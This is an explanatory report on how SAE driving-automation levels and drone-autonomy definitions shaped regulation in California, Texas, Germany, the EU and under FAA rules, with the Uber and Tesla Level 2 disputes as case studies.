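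SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". According to SAE, a feature that sometimes depends on a remote person for the fallback isn't Level 4, but that doesn't mean the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant", since J3016 sets no requirements.

### Laws built on the same divisions

Lawmakers attached duties to these divisions anyway, although only some of them used SAE's numbers.

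| Law | What the category triggers | Who bears the main duties | Who assigns the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's testing rules | A permit, insurance and usually a test driver | Manufacturer | Manufacturer first, then the motor vehicle department |
| Texas, 2017 | Permission to drive with nobody at the wheel, on conditions | Owner of the driving system | The company, with no application |
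| Germany, 2017 | Permission for the driver to look away; data recording | Driver, vehicle keeper and manufacturer | Manufacturer, subject to vehicle approval |
| Germany, 2021 | Permission to run without a driver in an approved area | Keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer | Federal and state authorities |
| UN Regulation 157 | Technical requirements for approval | Manufacturer | National approval authority |

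**California** used the levels most directly. Its 2012 statute covered technology able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) implements the statute by requiring a permit for test vehicles capable of operating at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. It excludes driver assistance systems that cannot drive for a sustained period without constant human control or monitoring. Like SAE, the department classifies a car the same way whether or not someone is monitoring it.

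A company that wants a permit must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must first test its vehicles off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to each intended design domain. During testing, it may not charge passengers, and unless it has a driverless permit, it must keep a trained test driver at the wheel, ready to take over. To get a driverless permit, the company must also certify that the vehicle meets SAE's description of Level 4 or 5, as the California DMV (2018) explained in its reasons for the rule. Separate rules apply to "deployment", which the *California Code of Regulations* (2018) defines to include selling the vehicles, charging for rides and letting the public operate them outside a testing programme.

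These rules referred to the September 2016 edition of J3016, and the department kept using it after SAE issued the 2018 revision. Fixing the edition stops a private committee from changing who needs a state permit, but it also means that engineers and regulators may be using different definitions. For instance, the 2016 edition limited vehicles built for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but in 2021 SAE began to allow Level 3 for such vehicles if a remote person was ready to take over.

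California has since tied its law more closely to the scale. The California Legislature's *AB 1777* added Levels 3 to 5 to the statutory definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the DMV then rewrote its regulations around the scale's 2021 edition. The new *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also covers vehicles "designed with the goal of" operating at those levels. It lets the department classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, so the manufacturer's label no longer has to determine the classification. For example, the department could use a company's statement to the press that it is building a driverless car as evidence against a Level 2 label.

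**Texas** passed a permissive law, S.B. 2205, in 2017. It did not mention SAE's numbers, but its definition of an automated driving system corresponded to Levels 4 and 5. A 2025 act later replaced that definition. Under the 2017 law, a vehicle with such a system could use public roads with nobody inside if it was insured, registered, able to obey traffic law, compliant with federal safety standards and equipped with a recording device. The law treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, and it barred cities from adding their own rules.

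California required companies to apply for permission to operate vehicles in its legal category. Until 2025, Texas let companies operate vehicles in its category without applying, so officials there would probably have examined a company's classification only after a crash or a traffic stop.

**Germany** addressed the problem that BASt's lawyers had identified by amending its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The amended act lets drivers turn their attention away from traffic while a highly or fully automated system is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks or when it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Anyone who switches on such a system and uses it to control the car still counts as the driver, so the traffic code applies to that person even if they aren't watching the road when the car breaks a rule.

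The manufacturer has to declare in a binding system description that the vehicle meets the act's technical conditions. Among other things, the vehicle must recognise when the driver has to take over and give enough warning. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the amendment kept Germany's existing liability for vehicle keepers, doubled the maximum amounts and added rules on data processing. A court can use the data to establish whether the person or the system was driving at a given time, which would otherwise be difficult.

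The 2021 German act covers vehicles that operate without a driver in a defined area, and people usually describe it as a Level 4 law. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area. In place of a driver, the act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch it constantly. The keeper must arrange supervision and maintenance. The authorities approve a particular vehicle for particular roads, so a company can't obtain these permissions by declaring a level.

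**UN Regulation 157**, in force since January 2021, sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems in countries that apply it. UN officials presented it as the first binding international rule on Level 3 automation. Earlier UN rules had regulated steering by function and speed. When BASt's group was working, Regulation 79 required automatic steering to switch off just above 10 km/h, so even the motorway assistant could not have been approved for motorway speeds.

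Regulation 157 originally allowed a system to drive at up to 60 km/h in one lane, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system has to check that the driver is available, request a takeover in time, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. A national authority approves the system after tests, which can show whether it stops when nobody answers a takeover request but not whether it "is" Level 3.

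### One car, classified twice

Suppose a manufacturer builds a car that can steer, brake and change lanes on a motorway, and sells it in two versions with identical cameras, computers and brakes. One comes with instructions to watch the road at all times, and the other lets the driver look away until the car signals the driver to take over. The first is at Level 2, like BASt's motorway assistant, and the second is at Level 3, like the chauffeur. The two levels carry different duties.

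| Duty | Driver told to watch (Level 2) | Driver allowed to look away (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Driver, at all times | System |
| Detecting that the system has failed | Driver | System, which must warn the driver in time |
| Taking over | At once, with or without a warning | When the system asks, or when the car has obviously failed |
| Keeping to the design conditions | Driver decides when use is appropriate | System must not operate outside them |
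| Permit for testing in California | Not required | Required, with proof of $5 million in cover |
| Permit for sale to the public in California | Not required | Required |
| Recording who was driving, under Germany's 2017 act | Not required | Required |

A driver who hits a stationary lorry while reading messages has plainly failed to supervise if the car is Level 2. In a Level 3 car, the driver was allowed to read, so investigators would ask whether the system requested a takeover early enough and whether the driver responded. The difference may matter less to the lorry's owner. In Germany, the car's keeper is liable in either case, without proof that the driver was at fault.

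The manufacturer can honestly choose Level 3 for such a car only if it is confident that the system will detect when it is reaching its limits and give the driver enough time to take over. Even then, it may prefer Level 2, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road and avoids the California permit.

SAE accepts that testing cannot conclusively settle a system's level. It describes Level 2 features as unable to recognise or respond to some events, which could be read to mean that a car that reliably handled everything on the motorway would no longer fit the definition. But nearly every system misses some events.

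European rules in 2021 also gave the manufacturer a practical reason to choose Level 2. Regulation 157 did not yet cover lane changes or speeds above 60 km/h, so the manufacturer would have had to remove those functions to get approval for the Level 3 version, which would have let the driver look away.

### The case for a common vocabulary, and the warnings

The SAE group that wrote J3016 defends it mainly as a shared language. Barbara Wendling, a Mercedes-Benz engineer who chaired the group, said in Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* that engineers, legislators and regulators would have hindered one another without common terms. "Driverless" could mean an empty car, or one whose driver was not steering at that moment. SAE offered the standard free so that legislatures could use it.

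The author interviewed by Autonomous Vehicle Engineering conceded that J3016 was a convention and could have been different. But it was comprehensive and consistent, and even its critics needed its terms to argue about it. The explanatory page *Driving Automation Definitions* adds that a developer who states a feature's level and design domain is making a promise to the public about what the feature can do. Regulators and buyers can hold a company to such a promise more easily than to a word like "self-driving".

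SAE's J3016 lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among its aims, so a legislature that uses Level 3 to define which vehicles a law covers is using the levels as SAE intended. It goes beyond SAE's purpose if it treats a level as evidence that a vehicle is safe, or as a technical standard that a vehicle can fail.

Federal officials warned states against legislating too early. In 2013 NHTSA said that regulating the technical performance of automated vehicles was premature, because systems at Level 3 of its own scale were still changing and Level 4 systems did not yet exist. It advised states to allow self-driving cars only for testing. In 2016 the Department of Transportation wrote that its guidance for manufacturers, which used SAE's levels, was "not intended for States to codify as legal requirements". It feared that manufacturers would have to build different vehicles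 for different states.

Both agencies objected to states setting detailed technical rules, not to the levels themselves, and NHTSA's own advice on testing covered vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. SAE's account of how manufacturers assign levels raises a more serious problem for statutes. Classifying a feature with SAE's flow chart requires knowing, among other things, whether the system performs the whole driving task and whether it also performs the fallback. SAE notes that nobody can determine this by observation alone. A permit office that doubts a Level 2 label would need the manufacturer's design documents as well as a test drive.

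## Drone rules built on the operation, 2016 to 2022

Aviation authorities regulated drones without ranking them by autonomy. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a human pilot responsible for each non-recreational flight of a small drone, even if software does all the flying. The European Union's 2019 rules also required a responsible pilot, but based most other duties on the risk of the flight. Both sets of rules let software fly a whole route, usually on condition that a person can intervene.

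### Why regulators started with the pilot

*The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union* (Truxal and Scott, 2024) traces the treaty rule on pilotless aircraft to the Paris Convention of 1919, as amended in 1929. An aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" needed special authorization to fly without one over another member state. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, kept almost the same wording. The rule covered any aircraft that could fly without a pilot, but restricted it only when it did so abroad.

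The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, distinguishes autonomous aircraft from remotely piloted ones, which a pilot flies from a control station. According to *Autonomous Operations Basics*, ICAO guidance describes an autonomous unmanned aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". ASTM International, a standards body, calls a system autonomous if it can make decisions independently. A drone that plans its own route but obeys a pilot's orders is therefore autonomous under ASTM's definition but not under ICAO's.

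ICAO's distinction suits aviation law because the law already gives pilots duties, such as giving way to other aircraft. If nobody can redirect an aircraft, nobody can perform those duties during the flight. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) also gave a practical reason, which was that the agency had too little data to show that onboard equipment could replace a person's ability to see and avoid other aircraft.

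### Part 107 and the pre-programmed flight

The FAA's rule for small drones, Part 107, took effect in August 2016 and covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The FAA decided that these aircraft didn't need airworthiness certificates if their operators followed limits on where and how they flew. Part 107 requires a **remote pilot in command**, the person legally responsible for the flight, who must be at least 16 and normally has to pass a knowledge test. The FAA put the cost of qualifying at about $150.

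The main duties, as they stand in the eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the US government's online text of the rule, are:

- The remote pilot is "directly responsible" for the operation and has final authority over it.
- The pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must ensure that it poses no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason.
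- The pilot must be able to see the drone without binoculars or a camera throughout the flight, although a visual observer may do the actual watching.
- Nobody may act as pilot for more than one drone at a time.

More than 4,600 people and organizations commented on the draft, and they disagreed about automation. The airline pilots' union ALPA generally opposed autonomous flight. The Air Medical Operators Association said that evidence for automatic collision avoidance "would have to be overwhelming". One supporter replied that a computer can make hundreds of corrections per second, so automated flight may be safer than manual flight. The Property Drone Consortium asked the FAA to allow flights in which the pilot could always intervene but didn't need to.

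The FAA's final rule is close to the consortium's request. The agency used "autonomous" for a flight in which the pilot loads a plan and the autopilot makes the control inputs. The rule allows such flights if the pilot can change the route or altitude, or order the drone to land immediately. The pilot doesn't need a joystick, since a command to climb, circle or return home is enough. The National Academies explain that even a fully pre-programmed flight needs a control link, because the pilot must be able to take command to avoid a collision.

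A farmer's drone may therefore take off, photograph a field in strips and land without anyone touching the controls. If a crop-spraying plane approaches, the pilot or an observer has to notice it, and the pilot has to move the drone out of the way. If the control link fails, the drone might continue its route or fly home, and nobody can direct it until the link returns. The FAA accepted that this can happen but expects the pilot to plan ahead so that a lost link doesn't create an undue hazard.

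The agency did not let automation replace the pilot's authority. It declined to require geofencing, software that stops a drone from crossing set boundaries, because no technical standards existed for it and a pilot might need to cross a boundary in an emergency. It also barred a pilot from using automation to fly several drones at once.

The FAA can waive many of the limits if an applicant shows that a particular operation would be safe. The waivable rules listed in the eCFR include the visual line of sight requirement, the limit of one drone per pilot, and the restriction on flying over people, but not the duty to have a responsible pilot who can direct the drone. With the right waivers, one pilot could run several drones **beyond visual line of sight** (BVLOS) but would still have to be able to redirect each of them.

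Waiver applicants may cite geofencing or other technology as evidence of safety. Automation can help a company get a waiver, but no particular degree of automation entitles it to one. The FAA does not waive the line-of-sight rule for carrying other people's goods for payment, so a parcel company must make deliveries beyond visual line of sight under other aviation rules.

### Three categories of flight in Europe

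The EU based its drone rules on the operation because the same drone can pose very different risks in different places. Aviation safety rules had traditionally been based on the aircraft, according to *The Basic Premises of EU Regulations Regarding the Safety of Unmanned Aircraft* (Kasprzyk, 2022). Under the new approach, who operates the drone and why matter less than the danger to people on the ground and in the air. A business does not need authorization merely because it charges for a flight.

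The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) calls for rules "proportionate to the nature and risk of the operation". It divides flights into three categories. Most of its provisions have applied since the end of 2020.

| Category | Flights it covers | Main requirement before flying |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Drone under 25 kg, in sight, no higher than 120 m and a safe distance from people; no dropped items or dangerous goods | No authorization, but the drone must meet product rules and the pilot must know the operating rules |
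| Specific | Flights that break any of the open category's limits but don't belong in the certified category | Authorization from a national authority, supported by a risk assessment |
| Certified | Flights carrying people, and some flights over crowds or with dangerous goods | Checks similar to those for crewed aviation |

Operators in the specific category can avoid the individual assessment if they follow a standard scenario, a set of conditions whose risks the regulator has already analysed. In one scenario, a drone may fly up to 2 km from its pilot with the help of observers, and the operator only has to submit a declaration. The EU postponed these scenarios because the technical standards for the drones weren't ready.

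The regulation defines autonomous operations but doesn't divide autonomy into levels. An operation is autonomous if the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). A flight on a pre-programmed route is "automatic" rather than autonomous if the pilot can still intervene. Guidance that Truxal and Scott quote also excludes from the definition the part of a flight after the control link has failed or emergency procedures have begun. Without that exclusion, a radio fault could turn an ordinary flight into an autonomous operation.

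In the open category, the EU allows automatic drone operations but not autonomous ones. No authority examines these flights beforehand, so nobody would have checked whether the drone could fly safely without a pilot. An operator that wants to fly autonomously can apply in the specific category, where it must show the authority that the flight is safe enough.

The definitions produce different results for three simple flights.

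| Flight | ASTM's term | ICAO and EU | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route, pilot can redirect the drone | Automated | Not autonomous | Allowed |
| Fixed route, nobody can redirect the drone | Automated | Autonomous | Not allowed |
| Software chooses the route, pilot can redirect the drone | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Allowed |

The FAA called the first kind of flight "autonomous" in 2016, which makes American and European documents easy to misread. The legal result depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a simple drone with no radio receiver may face stricter rules than one that plans its own route.

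### A delivery flight under SORA

Operators seeking authorization in the specific category usually assess their flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, accepts SORA but also allows other methods (*Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2021). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA with contributions from companies such as Wing, Zipline and Amazon Prime Air.

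The example below uses version 2.5 of JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU's accepted method still followed version 2.0 in July 2024, according to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024). EASA's *Regular update of the AMC & GM* proposed adopting version 2.5.

SORA is designed to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels BVLOS with a drone 2 m across and a top speed of 30 metres per second. It first works out a **ground risk class** from the drone's size and speed and the highest population density under the route and in a buffer around it where the drone might crash. It can subtract a point if buildings would shelter most people, provided the drone is unlikely to break through a roof and doesn't fly over large crowds.

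The **air risk class**, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. The example assumes class b, where encounters are unlikely but not negligible. The two classes together determine the **specific assurance and integrity level** (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher SAIL means the company needs stronger evidence that the flight will stay under control.

| | Village route | Suburban route |
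|---|---|---|
| Highest population density | 400 people per km² | 3,000 people per km² |
| Initial ground risk class | 5 | 6 |
| Reduction for shelter | −1 | −1 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 |
| Air risk class (assumed) | b | b |
| SAIL | III | IV |

The drone and its software are identical on both routes, but ten of SORA's 17 safety objectives are stricter on the suburban one. On the village route, for example, the company can generally declare that the drone's design meets the objective for system safety and reliability. On the suburban route, it has to provide supporting evidence, typically from tests or past flights. A competent third party must also verify the operator's competence on the suburban route, whereas supporting evidence is enough on the village route.

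The company could return to SAIL III by fitting a parachute that earns another one-point reduction or by choosing a route over fewer people. In airspace with air risk class c, both routes would be SAIL IV, and in class d both would be SAIL VI.

Each population band in this part of the scale is ten times the one below it, so a point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. The boundaries can exaggerate small differences, however. An area with 510 people per square kilometre scores a full point higher than one with 490, but the same as one with 4,900.

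### Where automation enters the calculation

The company would get the same SAIL whether a pilot steered the drone by hand or software flew the entire route. JARUS designed SORA for all levels of automation, and the level is not an input to either risk class.

Automation appears mainly among the safeguards. One objective is to automatically prevent pilot errors from taking the drone beyond its safe flying limits. A company doesn't have to demonstrate this protection at SAIL I or II. The requirement is low at SAIL III, medium at SAIL IV and high above that. A BVLOS drone may also need a system to detect and avoid other aircraft, depending on the airspace. JARUS points to further guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience, so unfamiliar automation may receive extra scrutiny even on a fairly low-risk flight.

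Other parts of SORA assume that people remain involved. The objectives cover the crew's training, coordination and fitness to operate. JARUS defines a flight as "in control" when the remote crew can continue to manage it. That definition is hard to apply to an autonomous operation as the EU defines it, because the crew can't intervene even when the drone is working perfectly. JARUS and EASA have since described levels of automation separately.

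### What regulating the risk achieved

Basing duties on the operation gave regulators facts they could check. An authority can measure a drone, consult a population map and find out which aircraft use the airspace. An SAE driving level, by contrast, depends on what the manufacturer intends. A drone company gains nothing in the SAIL calculation by describing its software as less autonomous than it is.

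Regulators could also respond to an accident by tightening the part of the assessment that had proved too lenient. In May 2019 a drone on a test flight for Swiss Post crashed near a kindergarten after its emergency parachute system malfunctioned. EASA cited the accident when it proposed stricter ground-risk requirements, according to Kasprzyk. It did not have to decide how autonomous the drone had been. Under the resulting 2020 changes, drones heavier than 4 kg generally needed certification to fly BVLOS over inhabited areas.

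Applicants can still try to game a risk assessment. SORA's requirements for keeping a drone inside its flight area depend partly on the average population density of the surrounding area. For the delivery drone, the surrounding area extends 5.4 km, the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed. An operator could lower the average by extending the flight area over land it doesn't plan to use, so that the surrounding area takes in emptier countryside. JARUS tells authorities to look for this manipulation and prevent it.

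SORA also covers only part of the harm that a drone can do. It estimates the risk of killing people on the ground or in crewed aircraft, but leaves out privacy and damage to critical infrastructure, so a flight with a low SAIL may still be objectionable on those grounds.

### The pilot who only presses start

Neither the American nor the European rules specify how much a pilot must do to count as one. Someone who presses "start" and could press "land" meets the basic test of being able to intervene, even if the software does everything else. An operator could therefore keep a flight out of the EU's autonomous category by adding a landing command that nobody expects to use. This possibility is inferred from the wording of the definition, not from evidence that operators have exploited it. Nominal supervision of weapons raises the same problem, as Human Rights Watch argued.

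The line-of-sight rule gives the pilot a real role in ordinary Part 107 flights, because someone has to watch the drone and the surrounding airspace. That safeguard weakens as the drone flies farther away. Where observers watch at a distance on the pilot's behalf, JARUS recommends that they take less than 15 seconds to check what they see and tell the pilot. At 30 metres per second, the delivery drone would travel up to 450 m in that time, so a pilot who can in principle intervene may still be too late to avoid a helicopter.

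The FAA can attach conditions to a BVLOS waiver, and European authorities can examine the operator's procedures before they authorize a flight. Both can therefore consider whether the pilot would have enough information and time to act. But they decide case by case, which is slow and costly when companies want to make thousands of routine flights. The FAA later proposed Part 108, a separate rule for such flights.

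Responsibility is also unsettled when the pilot does little. Part 107 makes the pilot answerable for hazards that follow a loss of control "for any reason", which could include a software fault the pilot could not have found. Investigators then have someone to question after a crash, but that may not be the person who could have prevented it. Truxal and Scott expect the distinction between automatic and autonomous flight to matter in disputes over liability for AI. That distinction puts a pilot with a working "land" button in the same legal position as one who steers by hand.

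## How companies used the Level 2 label, 2016 to 2026

California requires a permit to test cars at Level 3 or above. If the driver has to watch the road at all times, the maker can call the car Level 2 and test it without a permit. Drone operators have a similar option in the EU, where they can keep a flight out of the autonomous category by giving the pilot a way to intervene. Uber tried a version of the Level 2 argument in 2016 and gave up within days. Tesla made the argument more carefully from 2020, and California's regulators accepted it.

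### Uber's week in San Francisco

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that it called self-driving, each with a person behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had no testing permit. That day, the DMV's chief counsel told the company in a letter that operating the cars without one was illegal (reprinted in Etopia News, *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars*, 2016). Twenty other companies had permits, covering 130 vehicles and more than 480 test drivers. These companies had to insure their cars, train their drivers, and report collisions and each time a driver had to disengage the technology for safety.

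Levandowski, who was leading the project, replied for Uber in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. He argued that the cars fell outside the state's definition of autonomous technology because they needed a human monitor at all times. That put them in the same position as cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system that Californians were using without a permit. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole and complained that the state was treating very similar technologies differently.

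The comparison with Autopilot was somewhat persuasive, since both systems steered while a person supervised. But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that under Uber's reading, California's rules for testing "with a driver" would not have applied to any vehicle. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) adds that a prototype may be capable of driving without a monitor even though it can't yet do so safely, which is why the company puts a person in it.

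Two days after Uber's launch, Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the California attorney general, threatened to seek an injunction. Before any court ruled, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the company took them off the road, as DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016) reported. By March 2017 Uber was preparing a permit application, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

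The DMV later wrote its answer to Uber into its rules. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) defines an autonomous test vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task but still needs constant supervision from a test driver or remote operator. A company could no longer avoid the permit requirement by arguing that a person was at the wheel. It could still argue that this person was doing part of the driving, because watching the road is part of the driver's task at Level 2. A test driver supervising an autonomous vehicle and a Level 2 driver watching the road would look the same from outside the car.

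### What Tesla told the regulator

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of employees and customers a feature called Autosteer on City Streets, also known as the Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta. According to a letter NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla, it could drive to a chosen destination on ordinary streets, respond to stop signs and traffic lights, and turn at intersections. The California DMV had been asking Tesla about its plans since late 2019.

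Tesla answered in a letter of November 2020, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), that the software could not recognise or respond to things including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. In December it wrote that it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system", so the finished version of City Streets would still be Level 2. The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* quotes Tesla as saying in the same letter that it had phoned each participant outside the company to confirm that they understood their duties as the driver.

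Tesla gave buyers and investors a different description of Full Self-Driving (FSD). It charged $10,000 for the package and promoted the idea that owners' cars would one day earn money as robotaxis. In January 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

DMV officials asked Tesla about the mismatch in a call on March 9, 2021. According to their notes, released by the California DMV (2021), Autopilot engineer CJ Moore replied that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality". Moore said that Tesla was at Level 2, and that drivers would have to intervene no more than once every one or two million miles before it could move to a higher level. The pilot then had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by people outside the company, and had covered about 153,000 miles,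 far too few to demonstrate such a rate even if no driver had intervened.

The Level 2 label spared Tesla reporting duties that other developers had. If the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). It would also have had to report disengagements. Tesla did file a report for 2020 because it held a permit to test with a driver, but it listed no disengagements, saying it had tested nothing in autonomous mode. On the March call, Moore used the word "disengagements" for the failures and deactivations that Tesla was tracking and studying on video, the kind of data its competitors had to publish.

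In an April 2021 letter, the California DMV noted that Tesla had said it would apply for permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above. That December, Gonzalez (2021), who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta was dangerous, after seeing videos in which drivers seemed to have prevented collisions. According to the Los Angeles Times (2022), the DMV's director replied that FSD fell outside the autonomous vehicle rules because it required a human operator, but said the DMV would "revisit" that position.

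### The "Level 2 loophole"

The most detailed case against Tesla's label came from William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), they relied on SAE's rule that the maker's design intent determines a feature's level. Tesla's website said that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman matched this phrase by phrase to SAE's definition of Level 4. They argued that if the intended product was Level 4, the beta was a Level 4 prototype, even if it drove badly and its driver had to watch it closely.

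Widen and Koopman then applied California's rules, which allow only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to test autonomous vehicles. A designee drives the manufacturer's car, not their own. Because Tesla's customers did not qualify, the two concluded that Tesla was deploying autonomous vehicles without a deployment permit. They added that if Tesla denied any intent to build a Level 4 system, its marketing was misleading.

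*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, used the term "Level 2 loophole" for companies' practice of putting experimental systems on public roads and avoiding oversight by describing them as driver assistance. The post also blamed the industry for promoting J3016, which is not a safety standard, as a basis for safety regulation.

Tesla maintained that the driver remained responsible at all times and had been told so. SAE assigns levels to features, and Tesla treated City Streets as a separate feature that would stay at Level 2 when finished. It told the DMV that "true autonomous features" would come later, with whatever permits they needed. In its December 2020 letter, Tesla said City Streets would "continue to be" Level 2, and the DMV's notes and letter from 2021 record Tesla calling it Level 2 outright. These records make it hard to support Widen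 and Koopman's view that Tesla worded its letters to keep its position flexible and never plainly called the beta Level 2.

Their argument about the website is stronger, but it depends on treating the beta and the promised driverless system as one feature at two stages of development, while Tesla's letters treated them as two features. J3016 does not say how much a feature has to change before it becomes a different one, and software that the maker updates every few weeks may have no natural dividing line.

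Smith distinguishes a system's "functional" level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its "aspirational" level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agreed with Tesla that FSD was functionally Level 2, because it plainly needed an attentive driver. But the name "Full Self-Driving" described Tesla's goal, and "beta" meant the software was still in development. Tesla had also told selected customers to stay alert because the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", which is close to what California expects of a test driver. In 2016 Smith had distinguished Autopilot from Uber's cars partly because Tesla did not call its cars self-driving and its customers were mainly trying to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was using the term "self-driving", and it was less clear that its customers were mainly trying to get somewhere.

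### Crash reports that depend on the level

Under federal crash-reporting rules, a Level 2 label reduces a company's duties but does not remove them. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact onward. The duties are heavier for systems at Levels 3 to 5. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

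| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
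| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report in some cases, such as a crash involving no other vehicle |

The maker of a Level 4 car must report a crash within five days if the car slides into a concrete post and needs a tow truck, even if nobody is hurt and no air bag opens. If the car is Level 2, the maker does not have to report the same crash. A company that violates the reporting order risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

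The 2025 amendment ended the one-day deadline for the first report of a serious crash (Mayer Brown, 2025) and let companies skip the monthly report when they had nothing to report. It also dropped the duty to report Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow. The amended order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

NHTSA addresses Uber's earlier argument in its definitions. A prototype intended to work as an automated driving system "in its mature form" counts as one whether or not it has a safety driver. Koopman and Widen could have cited that definition against Tesla, but the agency did not apply it that way. In a 2024 information request, NHTSA called FSD a "partial automation system", its term for Level 2.

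Investigators can learn from the crash reports which system was on, what the car hit and under what conditions, so a cluster of similar crashes can prompt a defect inquiry. The reports can't show which system is safer because, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies don't have to say how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. A maker with 100 reported crashes in 100 million miles would look worse by crash count than one with 20 in 5 million, although the second has four times the crash rate.

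Companies that know less about their own cars also look better in the data. A maker whose vehicles transmit data after every crash may report far more crashes than one that hears of them only when an owner complains. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. Companies may also ask the agency to keep confidential the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its design domain. Without those details, an outside researcher often can't tell whether a driver failed to supervise or the software did something no driver could have corrected in time.

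### The recall, the verdict and the marketing case

The main actions against Tesla relied on laws that apply to products at any automation level, so nobody had to prove that the Level 2 label was wrong.

In August 2021 NHTSA used the law on safety defects to open an investigation into Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. The collisions had caused 17 injuries and one death. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla updated the software to add more prominent warnings and more checks that drivers were paying attention. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and linking foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal ones. It immediately opened a second inquiry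 into whether the update worked, because updated cars had also crashed.

The second was a product liability suit. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver admitted fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026.

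A Level 2 label therefore shifts much of the blame to the driver, but not necessarily all of it. The jury assigned the driver two thirds of the responsibility, roughly as one would expect under a rule that the driver must watch the road. It also accepted that a maker can contribute to a crash through how it designs and sells a system that drivers must supervise. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but its size gives makers a reason to settle similar claims.

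The third action concerned advertising. The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) had complained to the California DMV that Tesla was the only carmaker describing Level 2 vehicles as "self-driving". The DMV brought a case in July 2022, citing Tesla's sentence about trips with no action by the driver, which Widen and Koopman had used as evidence of Level 4 intent. The DMV chose to treat the sentence as a false description of the cars on sale. The alternative was to treat it as a true statement of what Tesla was building, which arguably required a permit.

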